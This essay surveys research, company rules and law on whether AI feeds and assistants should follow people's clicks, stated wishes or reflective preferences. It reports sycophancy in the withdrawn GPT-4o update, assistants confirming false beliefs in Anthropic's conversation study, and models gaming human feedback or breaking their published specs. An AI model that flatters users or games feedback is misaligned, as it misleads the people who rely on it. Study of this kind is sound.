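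People slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, but they wanted its political tweets less than the recent ones. The algorithm's political tweets were more partisan and more hostile to the other side, and they made people feel worse about their political opponents. Yet in Twitter's own tests, people had spent more time on the platform with the algorithm than without it.

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten tweets each person most wanted to see. It contained less anger and partisanship than the algorithm's feed, but almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. The new feed did not significantly change how people felt about either side.

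Serving stated preferences would therefore have made these feeds more pleasant but possibly more one-sided. Someone may have good reasons not to want insults from political opponents, but if she also stops seeing their arguments, she will find it harder to correct her own mistakes. The researchers avoided some of this with a small change, picking the less hostile tweets when a user rated several equally. This greatly reduced hostility without showing people more from their own side. It also doesn't override anyone's stated preferences, because it only decides between tweets the user rated the same.

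The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, and the algorithm had picked around half of them, so there may have been few civil tweets from the other side for people to welcome. The audit also measured immediate reactions, which may not last. A separate experiment on Facebook and Instagram found that their ranking algorithms had no significant effect on hostility between political groups over periods of up to three months.

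### Quick clicks and considered choices

People may engage with things they don't want partly because they react quickly. *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) starts from evidence that snap decisions are typically more prejudiced than slow ones. An algorithm that learns from snap decisions should therefore pick up more prejudice.

Agan and colleagues compared two Facebook algorithms. People react to posts in the News Feed fairly automatically, but they choose friends from the "People You May Know" list more deliberately. The News Feed algorithm was less likely to show white users posts by their Black friends, and Muslim users posts by their Hindu friends. The researchers detected no such bias in the friend suggestions. This supports their explanation that algorithms learn more bias from automatic behavior than from deliberate choices, but doesn't prove it, because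 the two algorithms may differ in other ways.

Slower choices also do not necessarily reflect what a person really wants more accurately. The researchers accept that nobody can know this for certain, and they use "preferences" as shorthand for considered decisions, according to a summary by the Becker Friedman Institute.

Ranking posts by stated preference reduced the bias towards people of the user's own race or religion on Facebook, but on Twitter it favoured the user's own political side. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favour their political side deliberately. If so, asking people to slow down and reflect would remove only the biases they disown. It would help someone whose clicks reflect a racial bias she rejects, but it wouldn't broaden the political reading of someone who wants it narrow.

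*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) describes the same gap in radiology. An algorithm that learns from radiologists predicts the diagnoses they make in the moment, but its designers hope for the judgements radiologists would make on reflection. Predicting the quick diagnoses more accurately doesn't close that gap.

### Self-control and self-knowledge

Some people would use social media less if they could decide in advance. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song ran a randomized experiment that let people set limits on their future screen time. The option substantially reduced use, which is hard to explain if people were already spending as much time as they wanted. Temporary payments for using social media less also reduced use after the payments ended, which suggests that social media is habit-forming.

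Allcott, Gentzkow and Song estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. This figure depends on their economic model and on assuming that people judge better when they set a limit on their use than when they later want to scroll. It also implies that a platform that treated all scrolling as a lapse of self-control would be wrong about most of it.

A feed can also serve someone well while she learns little about her own tastes. Rafieian and Zuo, in *Personalization, Algorithmic Dependence, and Learning*, studied this with MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. They simulated one kind of user who chose films alone and learned from each one, and another who always followed a personalized algorithm. They scored the choices using films that real users had rated but the algorithm hadn't seen.

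Users who followed the algorithm got better films than users who chose independently. The algorithm even chose better than a simulated user who already knew her own tastes, because it could predict qualities that people discover only by watching. But the followers learned less about what they liked, so without the algorithm they would have chosen worse than the independent users. Switching the algorithm off at random for a small share of the time let them learn almost as much as the independent users and reduced their enjoyment only slightly.

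This idea is promising, but simulated users can't show whether real people would use those gaps to explore or just wait for the algorithm to come back. There is also evidence from outside simulations that personalization benefits people. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) cites a large field experiment in which personalized rankings made consumers substantially better off than bestseller lists did, although some gained much more than others.

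### The GPT-4o update

Chatbot developers learn from behaviour too, including clicks on thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

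OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which score replies on qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to the model's use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but its early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The thumbs signal probably contributed, but OpenAI's account doesn't establish how much.

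Before release, the results of OpenAI's automated behaviour tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the new model felt slightly off, but users in a small trial seemed to like it, so OpenAI released the update. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it could see from early use, including user feedback, that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. So users' reactions helped persuade the company both to release the update and to withdraw it.

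OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help with flattery that people tire of. But a model can also raise long-term satisfaction by changing what people want, as Alice's assistant did.

### Protests over losing GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o. Within days, the company restored the old model for paying customers. More protests followed before the company removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. By then, OpenAI had long since withdrawn the flattering April 2025 update, but many users still valued the model's warmth.

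*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from nine days in August. In about 27% of them, users expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and in about 13% they described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. Some users objected mainly to losing the choice. One compared OpenAI to a tyrannical parent who says, "No, you don't know what you want. I know what you want!"

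*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) found similar complaints among 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026, along with doubts about whether the newer models were adequate replacements. Users also had reason to feel overruled while GPT-4o was still available, because the head of ChatGPT confirmed in September 2025 that the system could switch models during sensitive or emotional conversations, whichever model the user had picked.

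Some users tried to rebuild GPT-4o through OpenAI's service for developers. In *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) quotes a psychologist who thought isolated people might benefit from practising social skills with a friendly chatbot. The psychologist also warned that some users could grieve for the chatbot as they would for a friend.

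When OpenAI (2026) announced GPT-4o's removal, it reported that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That figure probably understates how many people preferred it, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying customers and a newer model was the default. The posts probably overstate that preference, because those Lai studied came from just 381 accounts and people often write more dramatically in public than in private.

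The protests probably weren't a momentary lapse, since many of these users had used the model for months and said why they wanted it. But people would also defend a model that had made them dependent on it, and the posts alone aren't enough to tell whether a preference is a lasting one or one entrenched by dependence.

### Conversations that people may regret

*Who's in Charge?* looks for harm in ordinary conversations. Researchers from Anthropic and elsewhere used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. They call an interaction disempowering if it makes someone's beliefs less accurate, her value judgements less authentic or her actions less consistent with her values. By values they mean lasting principles that each person has to discover for herself, so this is an idealized standard. Since a conversation seldom shows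 what those principles are, the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for three kinds of distortion:

- Reality distortion: the assistant confirms unfounded beliefs, for example by telling someone that ordinary coincidences prove she is under surveillance.
- Value judgement distortion: the user hands over moral judgements, for example by asking whether her partner is "toxic" and accepting the verdict.
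- Action distortion: the user hands over personal decisions or words, for example by sending a partner messages exactly as the assistant wrote them.

The table's first two columns of figures come from the December conversations. The ratings come from a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations in which users had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down.

| Distortion | Severe potential | Signs that it happened | Ratings where there was potential | Ratings where there were signs |
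|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 0.076% | 0.048% | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgement | 0.01–0.1% | None found | Above average | Well below average |
| Action | 0.01–0.1% | 0.018% | Above average | Well below average |

Severe cases were rare, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. Moderate or severe potential for at least one distortion appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software. These figures are approximate. The AI classifier's rating was within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels.

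People generally liked conversations that could disempower them, but rated them poorly when there were signs that they had acted against their values. Some who had sent messages written by Claude said things like "it wasn't me". The low ratings are weaker evidence against trusting immediate approval than they seem, because they are partly built into the method. The researchers often identified these cases by the user's expressions of regret, so someone who sent a message and was pleased with it would not have counted.

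The ratings for reality distortion are more worrying. People who had adopted false beliefs still rated the conversations above average, and most showed no regret. Anyone who waits for users to complain would miss many of these cases.

Among the rated conversations, those with disempowering potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially from around June 2025. The increase came soon after Anthropic released new models, but it was gradual, and the researchers don't attribute it to any one cause. It also occurred within high-risk topics such as relationships, so a shift in what people talked about can't fully explain it. Users may have come to trust Claude more, or Claude may have made fewer obvious errors, so that a larger share of the feedback came from personal conversations.

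Training doesn't have to follow raw approval. The researchers also tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They gave it up to 32 replies to each of 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. Choosing the replies it scored highest neither substantially increased nor reduced the share of disempowering ones, which is a better result than the users' ratings would suggest.

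### Asking an oracle

People can depend on a chatbot without noticing. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) studied how often people ask AI to settle personal questions that have no agreed answer. A user who asks "Does this text mean that she is upset?" treats the chatbot as an oracle, while one who asks "What are a few ways this text could be interpreted?" keeps the judgement for themselves. The researchers make the same distinction for moral judgements, decisions and personal messages. For example, asking a chatbot to write a message counts as oracle use, but asking it to edit a draft doesn't.

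Fifty-two regular users of ChatGPT or Claude let researchers analyse 140,834 messages from their records, sent between December 2022 and August 2026. The share of oracle requests rose steadily over that time. Before seeing the results, participants said how they used AI, and only 12 correctly named their most common kind of request. Asking the chatbot to make a decision was the most common kind overall but ranked fourth in participants' own reports.

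When the participants saw their own records, 35 expressed surprise and 19 said they intended to rely less on AI for answers of this kind. One said she hadn't realized how often she asked what to think or do, and attributed this to self-doubt. But 25 said they used AI about as much as they wanted, while 23 said they used it too much. When asked how they wanted AI to respond to personal questions, 24 favoured an equal balance between direction and help with their own thinking, 22 leaned towards help with their thinking, and 6 leaned towards direction.

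This is a rare case in which people judged their past behaviour after seeing a record of it. They learned something relevant, so their dissatisfaction deserves some weight. However, the report labelled the two kinds of use "Tell me what to think or do" and "Help me work it out myself", and few people would be proud of the first. The researchers also didn't check whether participants later changed their habits. The sample was small, and people willing to share years of private chats may be unusual.

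Cheng and colleagues ran experiments to look for causes that the records couldn't show. In a three-week experiment with 1,015 people, oracle requests made up 5.4% of messages to a flattering chatbot, 5.5% to one that contradicted people, and 4.4% to a balanced one. A developer could therefore replace flattery with constant disagreement and still encourage people to treat the chatbot as a judge.

The researchers also trained models to leave more of the thinking to users. When 200 people compared replies, they preferred the more direct ones. They chose the less direct replies only when asked which would help them "develop their own interpretation". That wording is almost a description of the less direct replies, and people may not want to develop their own interpretation when, for example, they are choosing a dentist. Their answers therefore don't show that they would want less direct replies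 on reflection.

### Is regret a better guide?

Records show what people did with a system but rarely what they would have done without it. Uğurel and Yabe give the example of a woman who drives across town to a highly rated restaurant and leaves wishing she had gone to a nearby café. The platform might record a successful recommendation because she went. Judging whether it helped her would also require knowing how much she would have enjoyed the café. The same applies when someone sends a message Claude wrote. Without Claude, the sender might have asked a friend, written something worse or said nothing.

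A person who reports regret is also guessing about the alternative, even though she makes the comparison herself, and luck affects her answer. If a message ends her relationship, she may regret it that evening and feel relieved a month later. If her partner had been in a better mood, she might have given the same message a thumbs-up.

Regret is a better guide when someone has learned something that bears on her choice, such as how often she lets a chatbot decide for her, than when only her mood or luck has changed. Lack of regret needs the same scrutiny. The people who believed Claude's false claims were satisfied because they hadn't discovered the mistake. Many GPT-4o users, by contrast, had probably heard that the model was too agreeable and still wanted it. To show that these users were mistaken, OpenAI would need evidence that their posts and choice of model can't provide, such as whether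 they became lonelier or made worse decisions.

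## What people say they want, and what developers and lawmakers require

Developers could also ask people in advance which of their preferences an assistant should follow. *Reflection Mechanisms as an Alignment Target* (2023) reports a survey of 1,000 Americans that came close to this. The researchers ran it before ChatGPT came out, so they had to explain the technology from scratch, and people's answers didn't show that they had understood it until the fifth draft.

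Participants read about a personal assistant, a government adviser or a robot employee. Each was smarter than people and very good at fulfilling the intent of its instructions, but neither good nor evil. The survey asked how such a system should get its instructions, and how much people would trust it if it got them that way. There were five options:

- The company that made the system decides.
- The AI asks a wide range of people what they prefer.
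- The values of the people using it decide, and nothing else.
- The AI does what it believes its users "would do if they had a very long time to think".
- The AI considers many possible outcomes and takes the action it believes is best for society.

The last option did best for all three systems, and letting the company decide did very badly, especially when the question was about trust. Following users' own values did well for every system except the government adviser. People generally rated options that involved reflection above those that didn't.

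The researchers take this as a sign that people may accept AI that follows a process of reflection instead of anyone's present values. That is plausible, but the result doesn't show that people want an assistant to serve their own idealized preferences, which only the fourth option describes. The most popular option relies on the AI's judgement of what is good for society, which might differ from what any user would want on reflection.

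The description also removed most of the reasons to be wary. Participants knew that the assistant was "extremely wise" and understood people very well, whereas Alice can't know that about hers. It is hard to object to the best outcome for society without knowing what the AI thinks that is. Participants also had to give one answer for everything the assistant might do, though someone could reasonably want it to consider society when advising on an abortion and simply follow instructions when buying furniture.

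### For me or for other people

People seem to judge steering differently when it applies to them. An earlier survey in the same series, *Reflection Mechanisms as an Alignment Target: A Survey*, asked roughly 1,000 American workers about moral questions such as abortion. They generally liked the idea of society settling policy through some form of reflection, such as democracy. But a substantial share said their own view of abortion wouldn't change even if they changed their minds about relevant facts, such as whether a fetus is conscious.

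These answers are consistent if people expect reflection to change other people's minds. The 2023 survey gives a similar example, in which religious believers might all agree to let God settle a dispute because each expects God to agree with them. Support for reflection in general may therefore fall once reflection produces a particular answer.

In 2016, Lucia Reisch and Cass Sunstein reported that majorities in six European countries surveyed supported most of the nudges they asked about, such as calorie labels, but support was much lower for defaults that would take people's money without their clear consent. In 2014, James Cornwell and David Krantz found that people were more supportive of policies that steer behavior when the justification referred to "people" than when it referred to "you". Public support for a nudge is therefore weak evidence that the people it steers would welcome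 it.

Asking people to make trade-offs avoids some of this problem, since they can't approve of everything. In *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia choose between AI services for medicine, finance and education. The choices showed how much weight people gave to 11 ethical principles, including freedom and autonomy. Privacy, fairness and transparency mattered most overall, though the weights varied by country and type of service. The largest group, 47% of participants, showed no particular preference for any principle except responsibility.

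This might mean that most people don't mind much if AI limits their autonomy, but in the experiment "autonomy" was an abstract word in a list, and no assistant overruled anyone. The protests over GPT-4o suggest that some people care a great deal about choosing for themselves once a company takes a choice away.

### Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec

Companies have to give their models some answer, whatever the surveys show. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude’s Constitution*, set out how Anthropic wants its assistant Claude to behave, and the company uses the document in training. They ask Claude to pay attention to five things when it helps someone:

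- *Immediate desires*, or what the person is asking for, read neither too literally nor too liberally. Someone who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want its argument rewritten.
- *Final goals*, or why they are asking. Someone who wants one bug fixed probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should mention other bugs it notices.
- *Background desiderata*, or standards the person wouldn't think to mention, such as staying in the same programming language.
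- *Autonomy*, or the person's right to decide about their own life and work.
- *Wellbeing*, which includes long-term flourishing as well as immediate interests.

The first three mostly concern how to interpret a request. With autonomy and wellbeing, an assistant may have to choose between what someone wants now and what might be better for them. Askell and colleagues want Claude to care about people's flourishing "without being paternalistic or dishonest", and to treat them as intelligent adults who can determine what is good for them. They also warn against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants.

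On reliance, Anthropic's guidelines for Claude adopt an idealized standard almost word for word, accepting the kind "a person would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but if they have said they want to improve, Claude should take that into account.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which the company rewrote in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now need to understand people's intentions and values to act sensibly in situations their instructions don't cover. The new version is built around five values: models should be faithful to what people intend, minimize harm, be honest and open, support people's ability to act for themselves, and show care. A "chain of command" determines which instructions apply when OpenAI, a developer and a user want different things.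 According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new section on context explains how a model should use conversations and memories to infer what someone prefers.

| | Claude's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate requests | Interpret them neither too literally nor too liberally | Follow what people mean, within the chain of command |
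| Deeper goals | Look for the motive behind a request, without assuming too much | Help people pursue what matters to them, using context as evidence |
| Wellbeing | Give weight to long-term flourishing | Attend to the circumstances of everyone affected |
| Autonomy | Voice concerns, then respect the user's decision | Strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves |
| Flattery | Avoid it | Be truthful about what the model knows and doesn't know |
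| Engagement | Be engaging only as a trusted friend is | Since October 2025, avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance |

On engagement, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record a 2025 Model Spec section on respecting users' ties to the real world. OpenAI put that section at the "root" level, so neither developers nor users can switch it off. Earlier versions of the Model Spec also had a section telling the assistant not to be sycophantic. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

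In the 2025 version, OpenAI described the assistant as "fundamentally a tool" and aimed to maximize users' autonomy as far as was safe and feasible. The 2026 version aims to strengthen people's ability to choose. This change in emphasis matters because a person who hands every decision to a chatbot is exercising autonomy but may be losing the ability to choose. An assistant that followed the new wording might sometimes hand a question back to a user who only wanted an answer, and Cheng, Lam and colleagues found that people tend to prefer the direct reply.

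### Encouragement for a risky plan

Suppose Alice decides to quit her job and put all her savings into a lentil restaurant. The plan is legal and the money is hers. She asks her assistant to be supportive.

In the terms of Anthropic's constitution, Alice's immediate desire is for encouragement, and her final goal is probably to run a restaurant that survives. The decision is hers, but losing her savings would be bad for her long-term wellbeing. The constitution's closest example is a programmer who wants a bug fixed in a way that Claude disagrees with. Claude can voice its concerns but should still try to fix the bug as asked. By analogy, it should tell Alice its concerns about the plan, then help her with the lease and the menu. It can sincerely praise her research or her cooking, but it shouldn't tell her that the restaurant is bound to succeed. Amanda Askell, one of the constitution's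 two lead authors, says in *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (Axios, 2026) that saying something hard to hear can be a way of caring for someone.

The Model Spec leads to much the same reply. An assistant following it would help with the restaurant because that is what she intends, be honest about the risk, and support her agency by giving her what she needs to decide.

The case gets harder if Alice listens to the warning, decides to go ahead and asks the assistant never to mention the risk again. Respecting her decision means keeping quiet, but concern for her wellbeing is a reason to speak. Neither company ranks these considerations in a way that settles the case. One sensible reading of her request is that she has waived the warnings she has already heard. The assistant then shouldn't repeat them but should tell her if it finds something new in the landlord's accounts, though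 it would still have to judge what counts as new.

Written examples could help with cases like this. Mowshowitz's main criticism of the new Model Spec is that in many of its added examples, several considerations all support the same answer, so a model or a reader can't learn from them what to do when the considerations conflict.

Companies that build products on an AI system may also have a say in how it behaves. If a company builds a coaching app on Claude and tells it to stay upbeat, Claude should normally comply, since the instruction has an obvious business reason. But the more harm an instruction could do, the less benefit of the doubt Anthropic wants Claude to give it. An instruction to hide the risks of the company's restaurant franchise so that Alice buys it would be much harder to justify than one about tone.

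### Do models follow the rules?

In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against rules that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published. They split the rules into 118 statements, had GPT-4.1 write prompts to test each one, and kept 20 per statement. In the main comparison, each company's model replied to the prompts and then judged whether its own replies followed the company's rules. Anthropic's model passed 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%.

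One of their examples resembles Alice's request. OpenAI's rules at the time told models to be "rationally optimistic", and the test prompt came from a student who had failed an exam and wanted encouragement. GPT-4.1 broke the rule by making unrealistic guarantees, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave more balanced encouragement.

The scores don't show how often models break the rules in ordinary use, because the researchers chose prompts to produce both good and bad replies. They also don't show which company's models serve people best, since each company wrote its own rules and Google's dated from 2022. The models and rules are out of date. A model might be lenient when it judges itself, though averaging the verdicts of three companies' models gave similar results.

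A more basic problem is that a model can follow a rule without helping the person. One OpenAI rule told models to respond to emergencies with a disclaimer and generic advice. The judges failed several models for explaining how to perform CPR, which is what someone standing over an unconscious person needs. Ahmed and colleagues blame the wording of the rule. A developer who trained a model on those verdicts would make it more obedient but less helpful.

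Newer evidence also suggests a gap between rules and behaviour. OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update went against the company's Model Spec. In Mishra and colleagues' simulated medical conversations, Claude Sonnet 5 often gave in to caregivers who wanted worse care, which seems inconsistent with caring about people's long-term interests. 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026) reports that when OpenAI released the 2026 Model Spec, it said its current models didn't yet fully reflect the document and that it was exploring new training methods. So these documents are better evidence of what developers intend than of how their models behave.

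### Europe's ban on manipulation

The European Union's AI Act is stricter than a company's own rules because breaking it can lead to large fines. Since February 2025, it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, if all of the following are true:

- The technique aims to distort people's behaviour materially, or has that effect.
- It does so by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
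- It leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- That decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

A separate ban covers systems that exploit someone's age, disability or social or economic situation in similarly harmful ways.

These conditions idealize the person only slightly. The law compares what she did with what she would have done if her judgement had been left intact, not with what she would want after years of reflection. This makes the standard easier to defend, but someone still has to prove what she would otherwise have decided, and records of conversations seldom show that.

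The European Commission published non-binding guidelines on the ban in February 2025, which indicate how regulators are likely to interpret it. Under the guidelines, the ban can apply even if the developer didn't intend the manipulation. It can cover a system that picked up manipulative techniques in training, for example by learning to game human feedback, as Williams and colleagues observed with simulated users.

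The Commission also imagines a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people live more healthily and give up habits such as smoking. It concludes that the chatbot is unlikely to cause significant harm, because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. That is reasonable for smoking, but it means that covert steering can escape the ban if regulators agree that the result is good for people, whether or not they asked for it. An assistant that secretly steered Alice away from burgers would probably escape the ban too.

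Most flattery would also be legal. The law is better suited to stopping a system built to defraud people than one that is slightly too agreeable with millions of them. If a chatbot's praise persuades Alice to open her restaurant and she loses her savings, the harm may well be significant, but she would have to show that the praise was a manipulative technique and that she wouldn't have opened the restaurant without it.

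### Laws about feeds and companions

European law on feeds relies more on giving users a choice. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer at least one feed that isn't based on profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to predict what someone will like. Platforms must also explain the main factors in their rankings and may not design their interfaces to deceive or manipulate users.

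Letting users choose a feed that isn't based on profiling doesn't help much if the platform keeps switching them back. Slachmuijlder's *What would you tell your algorithm (if it listened)?* describes a Dutch court ruling that Meta had to make such feeds easy to find and stop returning users to the profiled one. The court called the switching a "dark pattern", a design that works against the user.

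A feed without profiling lets people avoid having a platform interpret their behaviour. It doesn't serve their ideals, and they may not like it better, since the Twitter users in Milli and colleagues' audit slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall. This rule also doesn't help someone who wants a personalized feed based on her stated preferences.

According to Slachmuijlder, Minnesota has passed an act that would require platforms to give users accessible ways to state their preferences and would limit algorithms that ignore those preferences. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* model bill, a draft that legislatures can adopt, would require platforms to take "all reasonable steps" to follow what users tell them. Such a requirement might be necessary. A 2023 report by the Panoptykon Foundation describes a Facebook user with health anxiety who asked more than 100 times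 to see less distressing medical content, but Facebook kept showing it.

The model bill would also require platforms to optimize for long-term value to the user by default. This could conflict with stated preferences if someone asks for more outrage. Letting the request override the default would avoid most of the paternalism, but the default would still apply to everyone who never makes a request. As with pensions, that could be a lot of people.

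American states have also begun to regulate *companion chatbots*, which people use for friendship or emotional support. New York's law took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Both require operators to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts and, in some circumstances, to tell people that they are talking to a machine. In California, an operator that knows a user is a minor must also remind them at least every three hours to take a break.

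These rules mostly leave adults' choices alone. An early draft of California's law would also have restricted unpredictable rewards and other features that encourage excessive use, but legislators removed that part. That restriction would have required someone to decide how much use was excessive. A reminder that the chatbot isn't human doesn't require that judgment, because it corrects a possible factual mistake and lets the user carry on.

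### Assistants as fiduciaries

When people rely on experts they can't easily check, the law often gives those experts a *fiduciary duty* to act in their clients' interests. Doctors, lawyers and investment advisers all have this duty. In *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, Erickson (2026) argues that chatbots designed to seem like understanding advisers, or at least the companies behind them, should have it too.

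A chatbot that recommends small-business loans on a platform funded by a payday lender would have to disclose that funding and put users' interests ahead of any lender's. It also couldn't share users' secrets in ways that harm them or prolong conversations at the expense of their mental health.

Erickson expects critics to say that a chatbot is a tool, like a hammer, and that tools don't have duties. He replies that hammers don't give personalized advice about every part of someone's life. A harder objection is that an assistant with a duty to serve people's best interests may ignore what they ask for. It might refuse to compare vapes, for example, because vaping is unhealthy.

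Erickson argues that a fiduciary should advise people and not act as a moral authority. It could warn someone about vaping but still provide the information, and refuse only in extreme cases, such as a request for help with self-harm. He would decide when to refuse by considering how severe and likely the harm is, whether it is immediate or gradual, and whether it affects anyone else. He accepts that each case needs careful judgement.

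Human fiduciaries offer some further support for this reply. A doctor has to act in a patient's interests, but a competent patient can still refuse treatment. However, a patient usually sees a doctor only about her health, while an AI assistant may help with her health, money and marriage, and this wider role makes it less clear what her best interests are.

The duty of loyalty is the strongest part of the proposal because it doesn't depend on a theory of Alice's better self. Whatever she wants, it is hard to see why her assistant should secretly work for a burger chain. The duty to serve her best interests is more controversial, and a law could impose the duty of loyalty without it.

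### Who decides what a user would endorse?

Anthropic's standard for reliance depends on what a person would endorse on reflection, which Claude has to guess in an ordinary conversation. Anthropic influences that guess through training, and an app's developer can influence it through instructions. Askell and colleagues suggest drawing on humanity's accumulated wisdom that flattery and isolation are harmful and moralizing is disrespectful. This helps in clear cases, but an assistant can't use it to tell whether Alice would later be glad that it had written every message to her landlord for six months.

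OpenAI's approach raises the same difficulty when a model uses old conversations to infer what matters to someone. In Europe, a regulator or court would decide what a person would have done without manipulation, usually long after she acted. Under a fiduciary duty, a court might ask what a reasonable adviser would have done. The person may be able to complain in each case, but none of these standards requires anyone to ask her beforehand.

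Developers could ask users what they want more often. An assistant that has written Alice's messages for six months could show her how many it has written and ask whether she wants it to continue. When Cheng, Lam and colleagues showed people records of this kind, they were almost evenly split on whether they relied on AI too much, so a developer who made one guess for everyone would have been wrong about many of them. Alice's answer would still depend on how the assistant worded the question, and she might change her mind, so the assistant would have to let her see and edit its record of what she wants.
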